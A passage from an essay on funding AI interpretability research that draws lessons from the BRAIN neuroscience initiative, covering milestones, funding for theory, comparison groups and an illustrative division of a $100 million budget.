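Experience in both fields supports BRAIN 2025's idea of pairing toolmakers with users. The laboratory that engineered a new worm strain for its own experiment knew what the tool had to do, and Google DeepMind's team learned most about SAEs by trying to use them. NDIF applies part of this idea by training users. Its award summary on HigherGov describes courses and workshops developed with a network of 63 universities and colleges.

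But users may ask only for help with today's problems, and the MICrONS map was useful for a question that was only part of its original purpose. Interpretability is also unusual in that some of the most important users are the company staff who check models before release. A public funder can't give them a grant and expect to see their unreleased models. It would need the companies' cooperation, which AI Forge is trying to arrange.

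Milestones should include questions to answer as well as numerical targets. NIH's panels set numerical targets but listed no questions for the second phase, and sparse autoencoder (SAE) researchers likewise tracked scores.

DARPA has given each AI Forge challenge a "driving question", which is an improvement, but the questions are very broad. One is how to turn recent advances in causal interpretability into robust ways to predict, explain and audit a model's behaviour. Nobody could say on a given date whether researchers had answered that. The UK institute asks some narrower questions, such as whether lie detection works as well on more capable models as on weaker ones. A team could answer this by building a detector on one model, fixing its settings, and measuring its errors on a stronger one.

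Fixed questions can also push researchers towards safe work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page says that one of its funds pays monthly in arrears, subject to milestone reports. That protects public money, but a team that needs the next payment to cover salaries has a reason to promise only what it is sure to finish. Setting questions for only part of the budget would leave room for surprises. Funders should also let teams change a question, provided they publish the original and the reason for dropping it. Without that record, a programme that revises its questions every six months could replace the hard ones before anyone learned the answers.

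### Reserving money for theory

The BRAIN programme's theory grants produced many papers for their small share of the budget, and NIH's 2019 panel wanted more theoretical work. In interpretability, much of the SAE effort depended on the theory of superposition. If Cammarata is right that superposition was the wrong diagnosis, a modest early investment in testing the theory might have saved years of engineering.

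The Alignment Project does fund some theory. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a grant to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who want to make the outcome of AI training more predictable. Ganguli also co-wrote the work on how many neurons an experimenter needs to record.

Theorists may already have plenty of ideas and need experiments to choose between them, and papers per dollar is a poor measure of whether a theory is right. The record doesn't show what share of funding theory should get, but theorists cost little compared with microscopes or large computing jobs, so a funder that reserves slightly too much for them loses little. The funder should ask them for predictions that others can test.

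### Upkeep, comparison groups and the number of grants

NIH's archives are scattered and insecurely funded because it planned for their upkeep too late. MICrONS is a better example of sharing, since its consortium put the data online in 2021 and the NIH BRAIN Initiative reports that other scientists have since reused its tools. Olah's point about studying the same network also matters here. Cammarata could return in 2026 to a claim he had helped make years earlier because the old image model was still available and unchanged.

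Nobody will need a detailed guide to the insides of a model that everyone has stopped using, so upkeep money for interpretability should go first to things that outlast a model, such as test systems with known answers, software that works on many models, and records of failed experiments. A few old models are also worth keeping so that researchers can recheck important claims.

Funders also need to plan their evaluation before awarding any grants. Bader and colleagues added a comparison group to the BRAIN evaluation only after reviewers asked for one. The Alignment Project could do better with records it already has. It received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so the 41 strong proposals it didn't fund could serve as a comparison group. In three years, outside scientists could check how many projects in each group had answered their questions, without being told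 which ones had been funded.

This comparison would be imperfect because the funded proposals were probably better to begin with, and some of the other 41 will have found money elsewhere. The groups are also small, so a gap of less than about 20 percentage points in their success rates could easily be chance. A lottery among proposals close to the cutoff would remove the bias from initial quality, but applicants might dislike it and the groups would be even smaller.

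The last lesson is to spread money over many groups. Fairhall credited this approach with the BRAIN programme's main successes, and interpretability researchers disagree at least as much about what to try. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six research orientations, from solving particular safety problems to explaining models completely. With so little agreement, a funder would be unwise to put most of its money into any one orientation.

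However, the cell census needed a large coordinated team, and small grants can't pay for experiments on the biggest models. Researchers can get around that cost by sharing equipment through NDIF, as they would at Fairhall's proposed brain observatories.

### Where the comparison with neuroscience breaks down

The best argument for the BRAIN Initiative's early spending was that neuroscientists couldn't see enough of the brain. Researchers with an open AI model can record everything inside it, copy it and change any part they like. This weakens the case for putting tools first in interpretability, where researchers mostly lack ways to make sense of the data. Outsiders still have trouble getting access to companies' private models, but better instruments won't fix that.

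The other big difference is how quickly AI models change. A mouse brain will work the same way in 2035, so a better microscope keeps its value, but AI companies replace their leading models within months. If models do more of their reasoning without words, the UK institute doubts that researchers will still be able to label SAE latents from the text that activates them. A ten-year plan with fixed technical targets would therefore suit interpretability poorly. Experiments on AI models are also much faster than experiments on animals, so funders can reasonably expect answers sooner than NIH could.

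### Dividing $100 million

The table shows how a funder with $100 million for a five-year interpretability programme might divide the money under a tools-first rule and under a mixed rule that follows the lessons above. The figures are illustrative, though the share for theory under the tools-first rule is close to the BRAIN programme's.

| Purpose | Tools-first | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Building and scaling tools | $60M | $30M |
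| Using tools to answer set questions | $20M | $28M |
| Shared models, computing, data and upkeep | $12M | $15M |
| Theory | $4M | $10M |
| Test systems with known answers | $3M | $12M |
| Outside evaluation and comparison groups | $1M | $5M |

The tools-first programme would spend most of its tool-building money in the first three years and most of its money for users after that. By the end of year three, its tools should work on recent large models and score much higher on trained models than on random ones, and perhaps 30 independent groups should be using them regularly. The programme would not need to have answered any important question about how models work, so it could pass its review and still find in year five that its tools are no more useful than a simple probe.

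The mixed programme would start with $10 million for building tools and hold back the other $20 million until some of the tools had passed the tests. The $28 million for users could pay for 40 grants of $700,000 each. In its first six months, the programme would publish 20 questions and say what result would settle each one.

By year three, outside judges should consider at least eight of those questions settled, including any with clear negative answers. At least one tool should have recovered half of the features planted in a test system, far more than most SAE designs recovered from artificial data. At least one should also have beaten the best simple method on data collected after the tool was finished. If no tool had done either, the funder would move the $20 million to theory and new exploratory projects.

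The mixed programme spends $9 million more on test systems than the tools-first one. If p is the chance that the tools would fail, the tests save an average of p × $20 million, so they pay for themselves when

p × 20 > 9, or p > 45%

That is a fairly high bar for a programme of this size. But test systems can serve many tools, so they need not cost much more in a larger programme. With $200 million held back and the same spending on tests, the bar falls to 4.5%. This calculation assumes that the tests are accurate. It leaves out the loss from rejecting a good tool and anything researchers learn from the tests.

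The mixed rule would do worse if progress depended on one very large project. A funder that had split its money 40 ways could not have paid for anything like the BRAIN programme's cell census. But nobody has yet shown that a particular interpretability tool would repay that much investment, so the mixed rule is the better choice for a first $100 million. If a tool did well under it, that would be a good reason to put most of the next $100 million into scaling that tool up.
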